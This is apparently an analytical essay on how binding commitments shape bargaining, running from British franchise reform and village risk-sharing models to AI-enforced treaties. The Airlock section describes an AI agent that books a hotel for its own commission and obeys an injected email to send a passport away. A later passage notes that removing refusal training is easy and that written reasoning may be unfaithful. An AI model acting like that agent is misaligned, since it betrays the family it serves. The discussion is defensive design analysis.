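Farm labourers rioted across the English countryside between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, in the Swing riots. Most of the riots fell between two general elections. The second, in 1831, was close to a referendum on reform, with the Whigs and a few Radicals in favour and most Tories against. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared the reformers' share of seats in 1831 with the number of nearby riots, allowing for their share in 1830.

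Reformers gained more where there had been more riots. By the simplest estimate, the riots account for about half of the rise in the reformers' average share of seats. Riots might have been more common in places that were already turning towards reform, but the number of riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them.

Aidt and Franck also used travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent to help predict how many riots a constituency would experience, because the riots began near there and spread along the roads. Estimates based on these predictions and on matching similar constituencies were two to five times as large as the simple estimate, enough to explain the reformers' entire gain. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the gap between the simple estimates and those based on travel time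 is an artefact. He finds that it appears because the original analysis ignored the possibility that riots had different effects in different places, and that each extra riot might not add the same amount. The simple estimate is therefore safer to rely on.

Politicians had to pass the bill, and they were a different group from the voters who saw riots. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), by the same two economists, examines the House of Commons vote of 22 March 1831, which the reformers won by 302 to 301. Peaceful campaigning, mass support for reform and self-interest all played an important part. Members were more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence on how members voted, but rural violence did not. Because the majority was a single vote, violence in towns could have been decisive, but so could each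 of the other influences.

Acemoglu and Robinson also rely on a quotation from the prime minister, Earl Grey, about reforming to prevent the necessity of revolution. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, found that the quotation joins two statements from different occasions. Grey made the remark about revolution in the House of Lords in November 1830, before any bill existed. Osborne argues from the rest of the speech that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change to the electoral system, such as universal suffrage, and not an uprising. On that reading, Grey was still conceding some reform to avoid a larger one, but the speech is much weaker evidence that he feared an uprising.

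How the rioters fared is a bigger problem for the theory. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and farm labourers still had no vote. The Whig government put down their riots by force, with the tacit support of the Tories, so for the labourers the outcome looked more like repression. Acemoglu and Robinson note that in their model, extending the vote has no value as a commitment if the poor remain a minority of voters. The evidence from 1832 therefore supports the claim that fear helped produce reform, but it does not show that the reform committed anyone to paying the people who had caused the fear.

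### Peasants in the Russian assemblies

Russia offers a more direct test of the claim that frequent unrest makes representation less likely. In 1864, three years after freeing the serfs, Tsar Alexander II's government created elected local assemblies called zemstvos. Peasants held roughly two-fifths of the seats in the first district assemblies, but their share varied by district.

In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2016), Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues compared each district's peasant representation with how often peasant unrest occurred there in the decade before the reform. Records of unrest are patchy, and whatever caused unrest might also have affected representation directly. To deal with both problems, they used variation in the historical causes of unrest, including how common serfdom had been.

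Peasants received less representation in districts where unrest had been more frequent. This fits the model's prediction and contradicts several other theories, in which groups that cause more trouble win more power. But a government might also deny seats to restive peasants simply because it distrusts them, whether or not its promises are believable. Later evidence also makes the model's explanation harder to accept. If the government had granted seats to guarantee future payments, redistribution should have followed the seats, but the researchers found patterns of redistribution inconsistent with this.

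Concessions may not even have calmed the peasants. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2013), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, compared former serfs with other peasants and found a large increase in disturbances among the former serfs after emancipation. This need not contradict Acemoglu and Robinson, who expect concessions to fail when the people making them keep their power. Emancipation changed the serfs' legal status but left the nobles with much influence over how much land the serfs received and what the serfs paid for it.

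### Other reasons for extending the vote

If elites had their own reasons to extend the vote, the ability to make binding promises to the poor would not have stopped them. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), argue that much of the British elite wanted a larger electorate. When few people can vote, politicians compete by offering favours to small groups. As the electorate grows, favours win a smaller share of the votes, and politicians gain more by offering public goods such as sewers and clean water, which benefit everyone. Members of the elite who lost more from favours to others than they gained from favours to themselves could therefore support reform without any threat. Lizzeri and Persico point to the growth in British towns' spending on public health during the nineteenth century.

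Party competition is another possibility, and Britain's second Reform Act, in 1867, is the usual example. In 1866 the Conservatives under Benjamin Disraeli joined rebel Liberals to defeat a modest extension of the vote. A year later Disraeli steered a more radical extension through the Commons. It raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. He may have hoped the new voters would be grateful, but the Conservatives lost the 1868 election.

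Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Disraeli expected gratitude, since the Act increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties, where his party was strong. They think both parties had come to see reform as inevitable, particularly after riots in Hyde Park in July 1866, and were fighting over its details. Disraeli did limit the transfer of seats from the counties to the towns. Their account is plausible, but it makes the two explanations hard to separate, because a politician who expects reform to come anyway has a good reason to write it himself.

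Acemoglu and Robinson argue more persuasively against the theory that countries extended the vote because values changed. The ideas of Rousseau and Paine had spread through Europe by the early nineteenth century, long before Sweden or Germany became democratic, so ideas alone cannot explain the timing. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mostly explain why British women got the vote, a reform they did not expect to shift much money from rich to poor. They also reject the theory that the middle classes extended the vote to gain allies against the rich, because most middle-class politicians in Britain and France opposed votes for workers.

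The theory that rulers democratise to avoid revolution also has support beyond Britain. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, bring together evidence from Europe and Africa and conclude that credible threats have systematically led to reform. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, is sceptical of every theory in which rulers give up power on purpose. He examined democratisations since 1800 and found that deliberate choice could explain at most about a third. More often, rulers called elections they expected to win, or began limited reforms and lost control of them. If Treisman is right, binding promises would have prevented fewer democracies than the model implies, because many rulers did not realise there was a threat to buy off.

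### What the vote was worth

The example assumes that the vote brings the poor the largest transfers available, forever. British experience is consistent with large gains. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Income inequality seems to have peaked around 1870 and then fallen, though historians dispute the figures.

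Evidence from many countries is less encouraging. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) finds that democracies collect more tax as a share of the economy, but finds no reliable effect on inequality. Rich people can gain control of a democracy, and middle-class voters may direct the spending to themselves. If the vote brought the poor only 42 units a period instead of 50, it would be worth 420, and they would lose only 20 by accepting a binding promise of 400 instead.

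Elites have also taken the vote back, as they did from Black Southerners. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but in 1850 the government disenfranchised 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power a year later. The vote is a stronger commitment than a promise of payments because it changes who makes the next decision, but it still needs someone to enforce it. It can nonetheless be worth more than any payment, because voters can demand things that nobody thought to put in a contract and can change their minds about what they want.

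Land reform in East Asia came closer to a binding promise. After the Second World War, the governments of South Korea and Taiwan feared that communism would spread from China to their countryside. South Korea's reform of 1949 redistributed half of the country's farmland, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that land allowed poor families to build wealth, which kept inequality from growing and made later revolts less likely. Land is also harder to take back than a welfare payment, so the farmers had less need of political power to protect their gains. The reforms made them much richer, but democracy did not come for decades.

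## What happens to each side's share when a deal binds forever?

Economists have worked out how each side's share of a deal changes over time, both when either side can walk away and when neither can. Most of this work concerns wages and insurance between poor households, but the logic also applies to treaties. When parties look ahead, a permanent deal fixes shares that reflect the balance of power they expect over its whole life. The deal goes wrong when that balance shifts in a way they did not expect.

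### Wages that move only when someone would leave

In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, Thomas and Worrall (1988) studied a firm and a worker who can each break a wage contract without penalty. The worker dislikes swings in pay and has no savings to smooth them, while the firm cares only about its average profit. Both would gain from a steady wage, which insures the worker against slumps. But in a boom the worker could earn more at the going rate, or spot wage, and in a slump the firm could hire someone cheaper.

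In their model, anyone who breaks a contract has to trade at the spot wage from then on, because nobody will trust them with another contract. Under the best contract that both sides will keep, each state of the economy has its own range of wages. The wage stays the same while it is within the current range, and otherwise moves by the smallest amount that brings it back inside.

Suppose the spot wage is £90 a day in a slump and £120 in a boom, and the ranges are £90 to £100 in a slump and £110 to £120 in a boom. A worker hired in a slump at £95 gets £110 when a boom arrives, and her wage falls only to £100 when the slump returns. From then on it alternates between £100 and £110. The same happens to a colleague who started at £90, so how well each of them bargained over the starting wage no longer affects their pay.

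A later review by the same economists, *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (2007), describes tests of the rule. In a large sample of Italian manufacturing workers, Mario Macis found that wages depended on the unemployment rate when the worker was hired, and on the best and worst rates since. The influence of the rate at hiring faded the longer someone stayed, as it should if old terms gradually stop mattering. American and British data gave less support for the role of the worst rate, the point at which the firm would want to leave. Thomas and Worrall find the evidence more favourable to a version in which firms keep their promises and only workers leave.

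### The rule for two parties

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, extended the rule to two households that both dislike risk. It fits the two states on the river equally well. Call the upstream state A and the downstream state B, and let *a* and *b* be the units of water they receive in a year. Let *u*(*x*) be the utility, or value, that a state gets from *x* units, and *u′*(*x*) its marginal utility, the value of one more unit. The rule concerns the ratio

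λ = *u′*(*b*) / *u′*(*a*),

which measures how much more an extra unit is worth to B than to A. With log utility, *u*(*x*) = ln *x* and *u′*(*x*) = 1/*x*, so λ is simply *a*/*b*. The 80/20 treaty has a λ of 4.

Under full commitment, an efficient deal keeps the ratio at its initial value, λ₀, in every year *t*:

λₜ = λ₀.

To see why, imagine a treaty that gave B 20 of 100 units one year and 33 of 100 the next. Both states would do better if A gave B one more unit in the first year and took one back in the second, because each would have a steadier supply. Swaps like this can help both states unless λ is the same every year. The value of λ₀ depends on how well each side bargained at the start, and nothing that happens later changes it.

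Under limited commitment, each side stays in a given year only if

*G* + *F* ≥ −*P*,

where *G* is the utility it gains this year by staying (a negative number if it is the one making a sacrifice), *F* is the discounted gain it expects in later years, and *P* is the penalty for leaving. For the circumstances of each year, this condition produces a lower limit for the ratio, *L*, at which A is only just willing to stay, and an upper limit, *H*, at which B is only just willing to stay. If *L* and *H* are the limits for year *t* + 1, then λₜ₊₁ equals:

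- *L*, if λₜ is below *L*
- λₜ, if λₜ lies between *L* and *H*
- *H*, if λₜ is above *H*

Automated enforcement would affect this model through the penalties, *P*. Ligon and colleagues show that if the penalties are large enough, the ratio never has to change, and limited commitment becomes full commitment.

The rule applies to politics too. In a model by Dixit, Grossman and Gul, which Ligon and colleagues treat as a special case, power passes between two parties at random, and whichever party holds it could keep all of a fixed pie. The party in power leaves some for its rival because it expects to lose power one day. Each party's share depends on its past support as well as its present strength.

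### The river treaty under both assumptions

When the two states signed, A could have taken 70 units by force and B could have taken 10. If neither expected this to change, λ could lie anywhere from 2.33 (70/30) to 9 (90/10). The agreed value of 4 is inside that range.

Now suppose B's outside option unexpectedly and permanently rises to 35, while A's falls to 45. B will stay only if it gets at least 35 units, so *H* falls to 65/35, or 1.86. Under limited commitment, λ drops from 4 to 1.86 and stops there, which raises B's share from 20 to 35. Under full commitment, λ stays at 4 and B still gets 20.

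If A's outside option rises to 90 instead, *L* becomes 90/10, or 9, and limited commitment cuts B's share to 10.

| Unexpected change after signing | Limited commitment (A/B) | Full commitment (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80/20 | 80/20 |
| B's outside option rises to 35 | 65/35 | 80/20 |
| The original balance of force then returns | 70/30 | 80/20 |
| A's outside option rises to 90 instead | 90/10 | 80/20 |

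The third row shows that an earlier split can lose its effect under limited commitment. Once A could again take 70 units by force, it would no longer accept 65. B's share would fall to 30, the most A would tolerate, but would not return to 20.

B won 45 units in the original story, rather than 35, because the two states renegotiated and split what a fight would have wasted. In the models, a party that leaves never gets another deal, and the parties make only the smallest change that keeps it from leaving. If B expected to get a new treaty worth 45 soon after leaving, its outside option would be close to 45. Real governments with a believable threat probably ask for more than the minimum.

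Imperfect enforcement would have a partial effect. If AI systems could make B lose the equivalent of 8 units a year by walking out, B's outside option would be worth 27 instead of 35, and its share would rise only to 27.

### When both sides see the change coming

The parties in these models know everything that might happen and how likely it is, and their contract has a term for each possibility. Such parties would not have signed the 80/20 treaty if they had expected B to grow strong.

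Suppose the treaty covers two equal periods, both sides value the second as much as the first, and everyone knows that B's outside option will be 20 in the first and 36 in the second. If B refuses to sign, its total utility is ln 20 + ln 36. A permanent deal that gives it *x* units in both periods must therefore satisfy

2 ln *x* ≥ ln 20 + ln 36,

so *x* must be at least √(20 × 36), or about 26.8. This is a little less than the average of 20 and 36, because B will give up some water for a steadier supply.

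Under limited commitment, A would offer B 20 units in the first period and 36 in the second. B is equally well off under this deal and the permanent one, but A does better under the permanent deal, which leaves it 73.2 units in each period instead of 80 and then 64. A gains because the permanent deal commits B to accepting less than 36 units in the second period, which B could not otherwise promise to do.

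A gave B an extra 6.8 units of water in the first period in exchange for B receiving 26.8 units in the second, when B could get 36 by leaving the treaty. The treaty may therefore look like a trap to someone who sees only the second period. If the periods are generations, it is less clear whether the earlier water makes up for the later shortfall, because the people who received the extra water are not the people who now go short.

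The amount B would accept also depends on how urgently it needs water. If it valued the second period only half as much as the first, it would accept 24.3 units in each period. A poor country with pressing needs would therefore give up its future strength for little in return, like the farmer in Krier's example.

Uncertainty has a similar effect. If both sides think B's outside option is equally likely to rise to 36 in the second period or stay at 20, B will accept 23.2 units in each period. If they put the chance of a rise at 1%, B will accept 20.06, which gives it almost nothing for the possibility. If its outside option then does rise, B gets nearly 16 units less than that option in the second period.

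So full commitment fixes shares according to the bargaining power each side is expected to have, and the losses come from shifts in power that nobody foresaw. Iran's government in 1901 could have charged D'Arcy for the chance that he would find oil, but it could hardly have charged for the demand that oil-fired navies would create. In the models, both sides also know the same things. If only one party foresees that the other will grow stronger, it can get the other to sign away that future advantage for very little.

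Surprises can hurt either side, but B may value a permanent deal's protection against them more than A does. With log utility, an even chance of getting 35 units or 10 is worth only as much to B as a certain 18.7, so B is better off with a guaranteed 20. B would prefer the gamble only if its chance of growing stronger were better than even.

### Patience, and deals that only one side can leave

Whether the initial split leaves any trace under limited commitment depends on how patient the parties are. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, considered two people in identical positions whose incomes vary. His earlier working paper, *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1993), fixes their total income at 1 and finds that they can sustain full insurance only if

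*u*(½) / (1 − β) ≥ *u*(*y*) + β*V*,

where β is the weight they put on the next period relative to this one, *y* is the highest income either can have, and *V* is the value of living without the arrangement from the next period on. The left side is the value of sharing equally forever, and the right side is the value of keeping a large income today and getting no help again.

In one of his examples, utility is the square root of income, β is 0.5, and each period one of the two, chosen at random, receives all the income. For whoever receives it, equal sharing is worth 1.41 and leaving is worth 1.5, so they will leave. They would stay if β were 0.59 or more.

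Under full commitment, the initial split lasts forever. Without enforcement, every efficient deal eventually settles at a fixed split if the parties are patient enough for full insurance, and the lack of enforcement then stops mattering. If they are less patient, their shares keep changing, and the initial split doesn't affect how much each can expect in the long run.

If only one party can leave, Kocherlakota finds that its share rises until it never wants to leave. *Optimal risk sharing and borrowing constraints in a continuous-time model* (Grochulski and Zhang, 2011) uses a similar model and finds that the party's consumption depends only on its highest income so far. If the AI systems in the river example bound A but left B free to leave, B's share would rise from 20 to 35 when B grew strong and stay there even if B weakened again or A grew stronger. This resembles the franchise model,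 in which the poor did best when an enforcer could bind the elite but could not stop a revolt. A would presumably want a larger share at the start in return.

### Evidence from three Indian villages

Ligon and colleagues tested their rule on 106 households in three villages in southern India, using six years of records from the 1970s and early 1980s. Households in such villages often help each other through gifts and informal loans that no court enforces. The economists treated each household as one party and the rest of its village as the other. They set the initial λ from the household's first-year consumption, then used its recorded income and the updating rule to predict its consumption in later years.

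The limited-commitment model, in which people could leave the arrangement, predicted consumption better than the full-commitment model. The correlation between predicted and actual consumption was 0.73, 0.62 and 0.76 in the three villages, compared with 0.60, 0.57 and 0.69 under full commitment. But a simpler version of limited commitment, in which λ returns to its original value whenever it can, did almost as well, with correlations of 0.73, 0.59 and 0.75. By this measure, the evidence that people could leave is much stronger than the evidence that changes in shares persist.

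The full rule better explained how consumption responded to income. In two villages, when a household's share of village income rose by 10 percentage points, its share of consumption rose by about 1.2 or 1.3 points, almost exactly as the model predicted. In the third, Aurepalle, it rose by 2.8 points, more than twice the prediction. But once the economists allowed for lasting differences between households and for good and bad years, the model's errors were almost unrelated to income in every village.

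The same version of the model predicted far more inequality than there was. Wealthier households consumed less than the model predicted they could have insisted on. Different values for patience, penalties and attitudes to risk fit the distribution better, but with those values the model predicted almost no response to income.

They suggest several explanations, including savings, which their model omits even though recorded income was 1.2 to 2.9 times recorded consumption. They also cite Foster and Rosenzweig, who found that altruism helps sustain such arrangements in India and Pakistan. Outside options seem to have limited what villagers would accept without fully determining their shares. None of the villages had perfect enforcement to compare against. A bad harvest is also a much smaller and briefer shock than a permanent change in the balance of power between states.

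### Binmore on renegotiation and equality

The game theorist Ken Binmore gives a different reason for thinking that enforcement affects who gets what. His book *Natural justice* (2005) starts from a thought experiment used by the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, in which people choose the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Harsanyi thought they would choose the rules with the highest total utility, while Rawls thought they would choose the rules that do the most for whoever ends up worst off. Binmore argues that Harsanyi is right if an outside power enforces the choice, and that something close to Rawls's answer is right if nobody does.

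His summary of the theory, *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), imagines a society of two people, Adam and Eve. Let *x* and *y* be their utilities under an agreement, *s* and *t* their utilities before it, and *v* and *w* the weights their society uses to compare them. With outside enforcement, they choose the agreement that makes

*x*/*v* + *y*/*w*

as large as possible. Without it, they choose the best agreement for which

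(*x* − *s*)/*v* = (*y* − *t*)/*w*,

so that each gains in proportion to his or her weight.

Suppose the weights are equal and both start with 10. One plan gives Adam 90 and Eve 20, and another gives them 50 each. Behind the veil, each has an even chance of being either person, so the first plan is worth 55 on average and the second 50. If an enforcer will hold them to their choice, they pick the first. Without an enforcer, whoever turns out to be Eve has no reason to accept 20 and can insist on going back behind the veil to choose again. Only a plan that neither wants to reopen will last, so they choose 50 each.

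In *The evolution of fairness norms* (2006), Seabright also attributes the egalitarian result to people's freedom to walk away. He suggests this could explain why many farming societies were so unequal, since they depended on slaves, who could not leave. As evidence, Binmore reports in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007) that hunter-gatherer groups as far apart as the Kalahari and Greenland had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. He thinks they shared because their neighbours watched them and would punish anyone who hoarded, not because they were unusually kind.

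Binmore's standard is equal gains, which can leave totals very unequal. If gains are measured in units of water and weighted equally, the 80/20 treaty already meets this standard, because each state gained 10 units over what it could have taken by force. Reopening the treaty thirty years later helps B because B has become stronger. A fight would then bring A 45 units and B 35, so the same standard gives A 55 and B 45.

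Enforcing the treaty would not make it utilitarian either. Harsanyi's result applies only when the parties choose without knowing who they are, and both states knew which of them was upstream. With log utility and equal weights, the utilitarian division of the river would be 50/50.

Binmore concedes that even the weights depend on power in the long run. He expects a society's ideas about who deserves what to shift until the fair division matches the one that hard bargaining would produce. In his lecture he describes fairness as a way of balancing power, not a substitute for it. He also says our sense of fairness evolved for small matters, such as who goes through a door first, not for the problems of nation states.

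Seabright's main objection is that the theory leaves no role for fairness. Selfish people can keep agreements without an outside enforcer only if they watch each other closely and punish cheats reliably. But people who meet and watch each other that much could simply bargain, and anyone who held back out of fairness would lose to someone who did not. If they watched each other less, determined cheats would have ruined many of the agreements that the theory is meant to explain. Seabright proposes that people are not entirely selfish, and that they return kindness and punish cheating even when doing so leaves them worse off.

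AI delegates would make the first half of this dilemma more pressing. Two states whose delegates can watch every sluice gate and bargain at any hour would have little need for a fairness norm to choose between possible treaties. Unless the governments told their delegates to care about fairness, reopening the treaty would give each state whatever it was strong enough to get at the time.

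## Can AI agents make agreements that nobody can break?

Nobody will leave a deal if the penalty for leaving is large enough, but someone or something has to impose that penalty. Courts do this for companies and individuals. Software already does it for some simple financial agreements, and researchers have proposed extending software enforcement to AI agents and governments.

### Smart contracts

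A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out on conditions the parties chose in advance. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Suppose a buyer puts 100 coins into a smart contract that will pay the seller when a courier confirms delivery, or refund the buyer if no confirmation arrives by 1 June. The buyer can no longer move the coins, and so cannot refuse to pay once the courier confirms delivery. When the confirmation arrives, every computer on the network runs the same code, reaches the same result and records the seller as the owner.

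But the contract controls only what is on the ledger. It can't make the seller ship the goods, and if the courier falsely confirms delivery, the seller still gets the money.

In the spring of 2016, thousands of people put ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into an investment fund called the DAO. The fund was a smart contract holding about $150 million, and its terms said that the code overrode any description of it in ordinary language. On 17 June an attacker exploited a mistake in that code. The fund paid out withdrawals before it updated the investor's balance, so the attacker could make the same withdrawal repeatedly. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, into a separate account, where another rule in the code held it for several weeks.

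Ethereum's developers used those weeks to write new software for the whole network that would return the money to investors. On 20 July most of the network switched to it. A minority objected that nobody should be able to rewrite the ledger and kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still owned the ether.

So the code ran exactly as written, but the agreement still didn't hold, because the people who ran the ledger agreed to change it. They don't always agree to such changes. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed code that several hundred digital wallets relied on, which trapped more than 500,000 ether. Nobody else had a claim to the money, but proposals to recover it with a similar change failed.

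Many developers now write smart contracts whose rules can be changed. Users send requests to a contract at a fixed address, which passes them to a second contract containing the rules, and an administrator can replace the second contract. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, can replace the token's code this way and can also freeze individual balances. It froze some in August 2022 after the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the addresses that held them. Ordinary users can't break the rules of such a contract, but its administrator can, and so can a government with power over the administrator.

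### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to bind AI agents that act outside a blockchain, for example by booking hotels or sending documents. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and get a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agency earns €300 if it succeeds.

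The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the €300. Anyone can host the Airlock, and both sides can check which software it is running because the processor signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded.

Suppose the agent wants to book the Hotel Aurora for the first night, at a cost of up to €900. It has already asked for a rating from the contract's appointed expert, an AI model with a fixed prompt, and the answer was 8. It submits the booking together with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The Airlock then takes four steps:

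1. It works out what the agent has to prove.
2. It checks the agent's proof of that statement.
3. It makes the booking if the proof is correct. Otherwise it does nothing and returns an error message.
4. It records the result, so that €900 now counts against the budget.

The agent has to prove that the booking cannot break the contract, whatever the hotel does. Let *s* be any state of affairs that obeys the contract and fits what the agent can see, and let *s′* be any state that could arise during or after the booking. The contract includes a model of the booking tool, *D*, which lists the changes that a booking might cause. The agent must prove that

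*D*(*s*, *s′*) ⟹ *C*(*s′*),

where *C*(*s′*) means that all the family's conditions hold in *s′*. Here the proof is easy. The family has committed nothing so far and 900 is less than 2,000, the rating of 8 is above 7, and the passport stays where it is. The full version also covers anything that might change while the Airlock is checking the proof.

The same check protects the family when the agent isn't acting only in their interest. The agency earns a commission from the Hotel Belvedere, so the agent tries to book a room there. The attempt fails because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests one and gets a 5, and when it requests another it gets the same recorded 5. Later it reads an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger's address, and its attempt to do so also fails. The Airlock needs no information about the commission and doesn't have to detect that the email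 is a trick.

The agency gets similar protection. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock releases the €300, and the family can't withhold it. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold from the start of the contract to its end, even if the agent is malicious. They also prove that the agency can collect only if it has achieved the goal. These results rest on seven assumptions:

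- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The models of the tools cover everything the tools might do.
- The routine that looks after the contract between the agent's actions never breaks the conditions itself.
- The Airlock runs as its designers intended.
- Its records describe the world correctly.
- The written conditions protect what the parties want to protect.
- The agent cannot act except through the Airlock.

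None of these requires the agent to be honest. But the theorem only rules out forbidden actions, so it can't make an agent do anything useful. An agent that never books a hotel still complies with every condition. A party that wants to be sure of receiving something has to get it into the Airlock's custody beforehand.

For the river treaty, an Airlock would control the sluice gates and run a routine that releases 20 units a year to the downstream state. Before the treaty started, its drafters would have to prove that the routine could keep the terms in every situation their model allowed. They couldn't prove this if a drought could cut the river to 15 units, but they could instead promise a share of the flow or let the treaty end in an emergency. In the basic design, the Airlock ends any contract that it might soon be unable to keep. This rule is sensible for a holiday contract, but in a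 treaty it would give a party that wanted to leave a reason to create an emergency.

### Enforcers for states

A family and a travel agency can ask a third party to host the Airlock and can go to court if something goes wrong, but great powers have no higher authority to host it or to judge their disputes.

One option is a machine that retaliates automatically. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of Soviet systems that could apparently launch a nuclear strike on sensor readings alone. A simple machine can be believable because it leaves leaders no time to reconsider, although the Soviet Union lost much of this benefit by telling hardly anyone about its systems. But simple machines are better suited to threats than to complicated agreements, and they make mistakes, with unusual weather having nearly caused launches.

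In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could promise not to use a large lead in AI to threaten its rivals' survival. One of their ideas is a switch that would cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. They compare it to the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The clause restored the sanctions automatically, but governments still had to decide whether to apply them.

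Patell and Guest also suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips as a deposit in a country it doesn't control. It could use them remotely, but if it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Choosing a large enough deposit is difficult, because chips that are extremely valuable today might be worth little to a country that had already won the race to powerful AI. It might also take them back by force, unless the host noticed the attack in time to destroy them. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this at present.

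Rivals could also enforce an agreement by retaliating against small violations. Forethought describes two powers that agree to grow at the same pace and punish each other for getting ahead. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. Cold War arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections so that each side could monitor the other, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that neither side could safely strike first. But commitment under such an agreement is still limited, because either side can break it.

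To bind themselves fully, the parties would need an enforcer that neither of them commands. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the steps in the Forethought essay that compares history to a roulette wheel. He first imagines a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It would:

1. align an AI system, so that the system understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal
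2. empower the system, either by letting it run the country or by making all police and military AI obey the constitution and follow the system's rulings in disputes
3. copy the system to many places, so that no single accident or attack could destroy it
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions have kept the same goal

MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

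*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains why copying would work so well. If each copy of a file has a 1% chance of being wrong at a given point, a majority vote of three copies will be wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and a vote of five about 0.001%. But this holds only if the errors are independent. If the designers misunderstood a clause, every copy will contain the same misunderstanding.

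An enforcer has to learn about new situations, and learning might change its goals. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests running several copies of the original system, giving each the relevant facts in a different order, and comparing their judgments. Less experienced copies could also question more experienced ones and report any they no longer trusted. If a new idea kept causing disagreement, the institution could refuse to consider it, or even halt philosophical or technological progress. The essay describes preserving information as close to solved in principle, but expresses less certainty that designers could give an AI system the right goals and keep them stable.

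The essay also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create the institution and let it defend itself. A dominant institution can use slow and expensive safety methods because it has no rivals to keep up with. Two states that share a river, or two great powers, would not have that freedom.

Leskelä considers a more modest enforcer that rivals would build together, which would only judge whether each of them meant to keep its promises. It would need far more computing power than any of the systems it judged, and even that might not be enough. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* but still can't explain most of what it does. The rivals would also have to keep paying to expand the judge as their own systems grew, so it would make sense only if the deals it made possible were worth more than it cost.

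### What each side would have to verify

MacAskill notes that a treaty between two countries would also need a way for each country to verify that all the police and military AI in both was aligned with the treaty. He thinks this would be possible in principle once researchers can read an AI system's goals from its internal structure.

Patell and Guest divide the problem into two parts. Each side has to establish that the other's known AI systems would not help it break the agreement, and that the other is not hiding any powerful ones. The second might require tracking most of a country's advanced chips to rule out secret data centres.

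Even the known systems are hard to check. Anyone who holds the file that defines a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so a system that passes an inspection may comply with those requests a week later. AI systems also help design their successors, so each generation would have to refuse to build a next generation without the same guarantee. A system could also do research that leads to a weapon without ever handling one.

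The inspectors could read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked language models about unwritten rules of international law. The models correctly described how a lawyer should establish such a rule, by looking at what states do and what states believe the law requires. Further questioning showed that the models had instead done a general literature search, including reports from non-profit groups.

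Inspections would also reveal secrets. A state that let a rival's engineers inspect its military AI might show them how to copy or defeat it, and such fears have blocked arms control agreements before.

An Airlock avoids some of these problems because the parties need to check only the software that controls access, not the agent inside it. Engineers from two states could plausibly agree on what the gate software does, but they would find it much harder to establish that neither army planned to seize the gates.

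Agreements can still be useful when verification is incomplete. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may already doubt that the United States could gain a decisive advantage, or would want to abuse one. Modest evidence of restraint might then be enough to prevent a war, and the reassurance might only need to last until the rival caught up. Such agreements are therefore worth attempting, but they work because the parties are fairly reassured, and a party could still break them.

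### How enforcement could fail

Enforcing an agreement perfectly can be worse than not enforcing it at all if the terms are wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. The agent could meet every condition and still book the family a useless trip. They suggest using AI systems to look for such cases before anyone signs. In the river treaty, a similar mistake could last for generations, because the side that gained from it would have to agree to correct it.

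A party could also put the mistake there on purpose. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that would let a state defend itself but not attack first. The weapons would have to detect an attack on their owner. Each side would push for a test that it secretly knew how to fool, either to use its own weapons first or to keep the other side's locked during an attack. Patell and Guest think a rule about location would be safer, since it is easier for a missile to detect where it is than who started a war.

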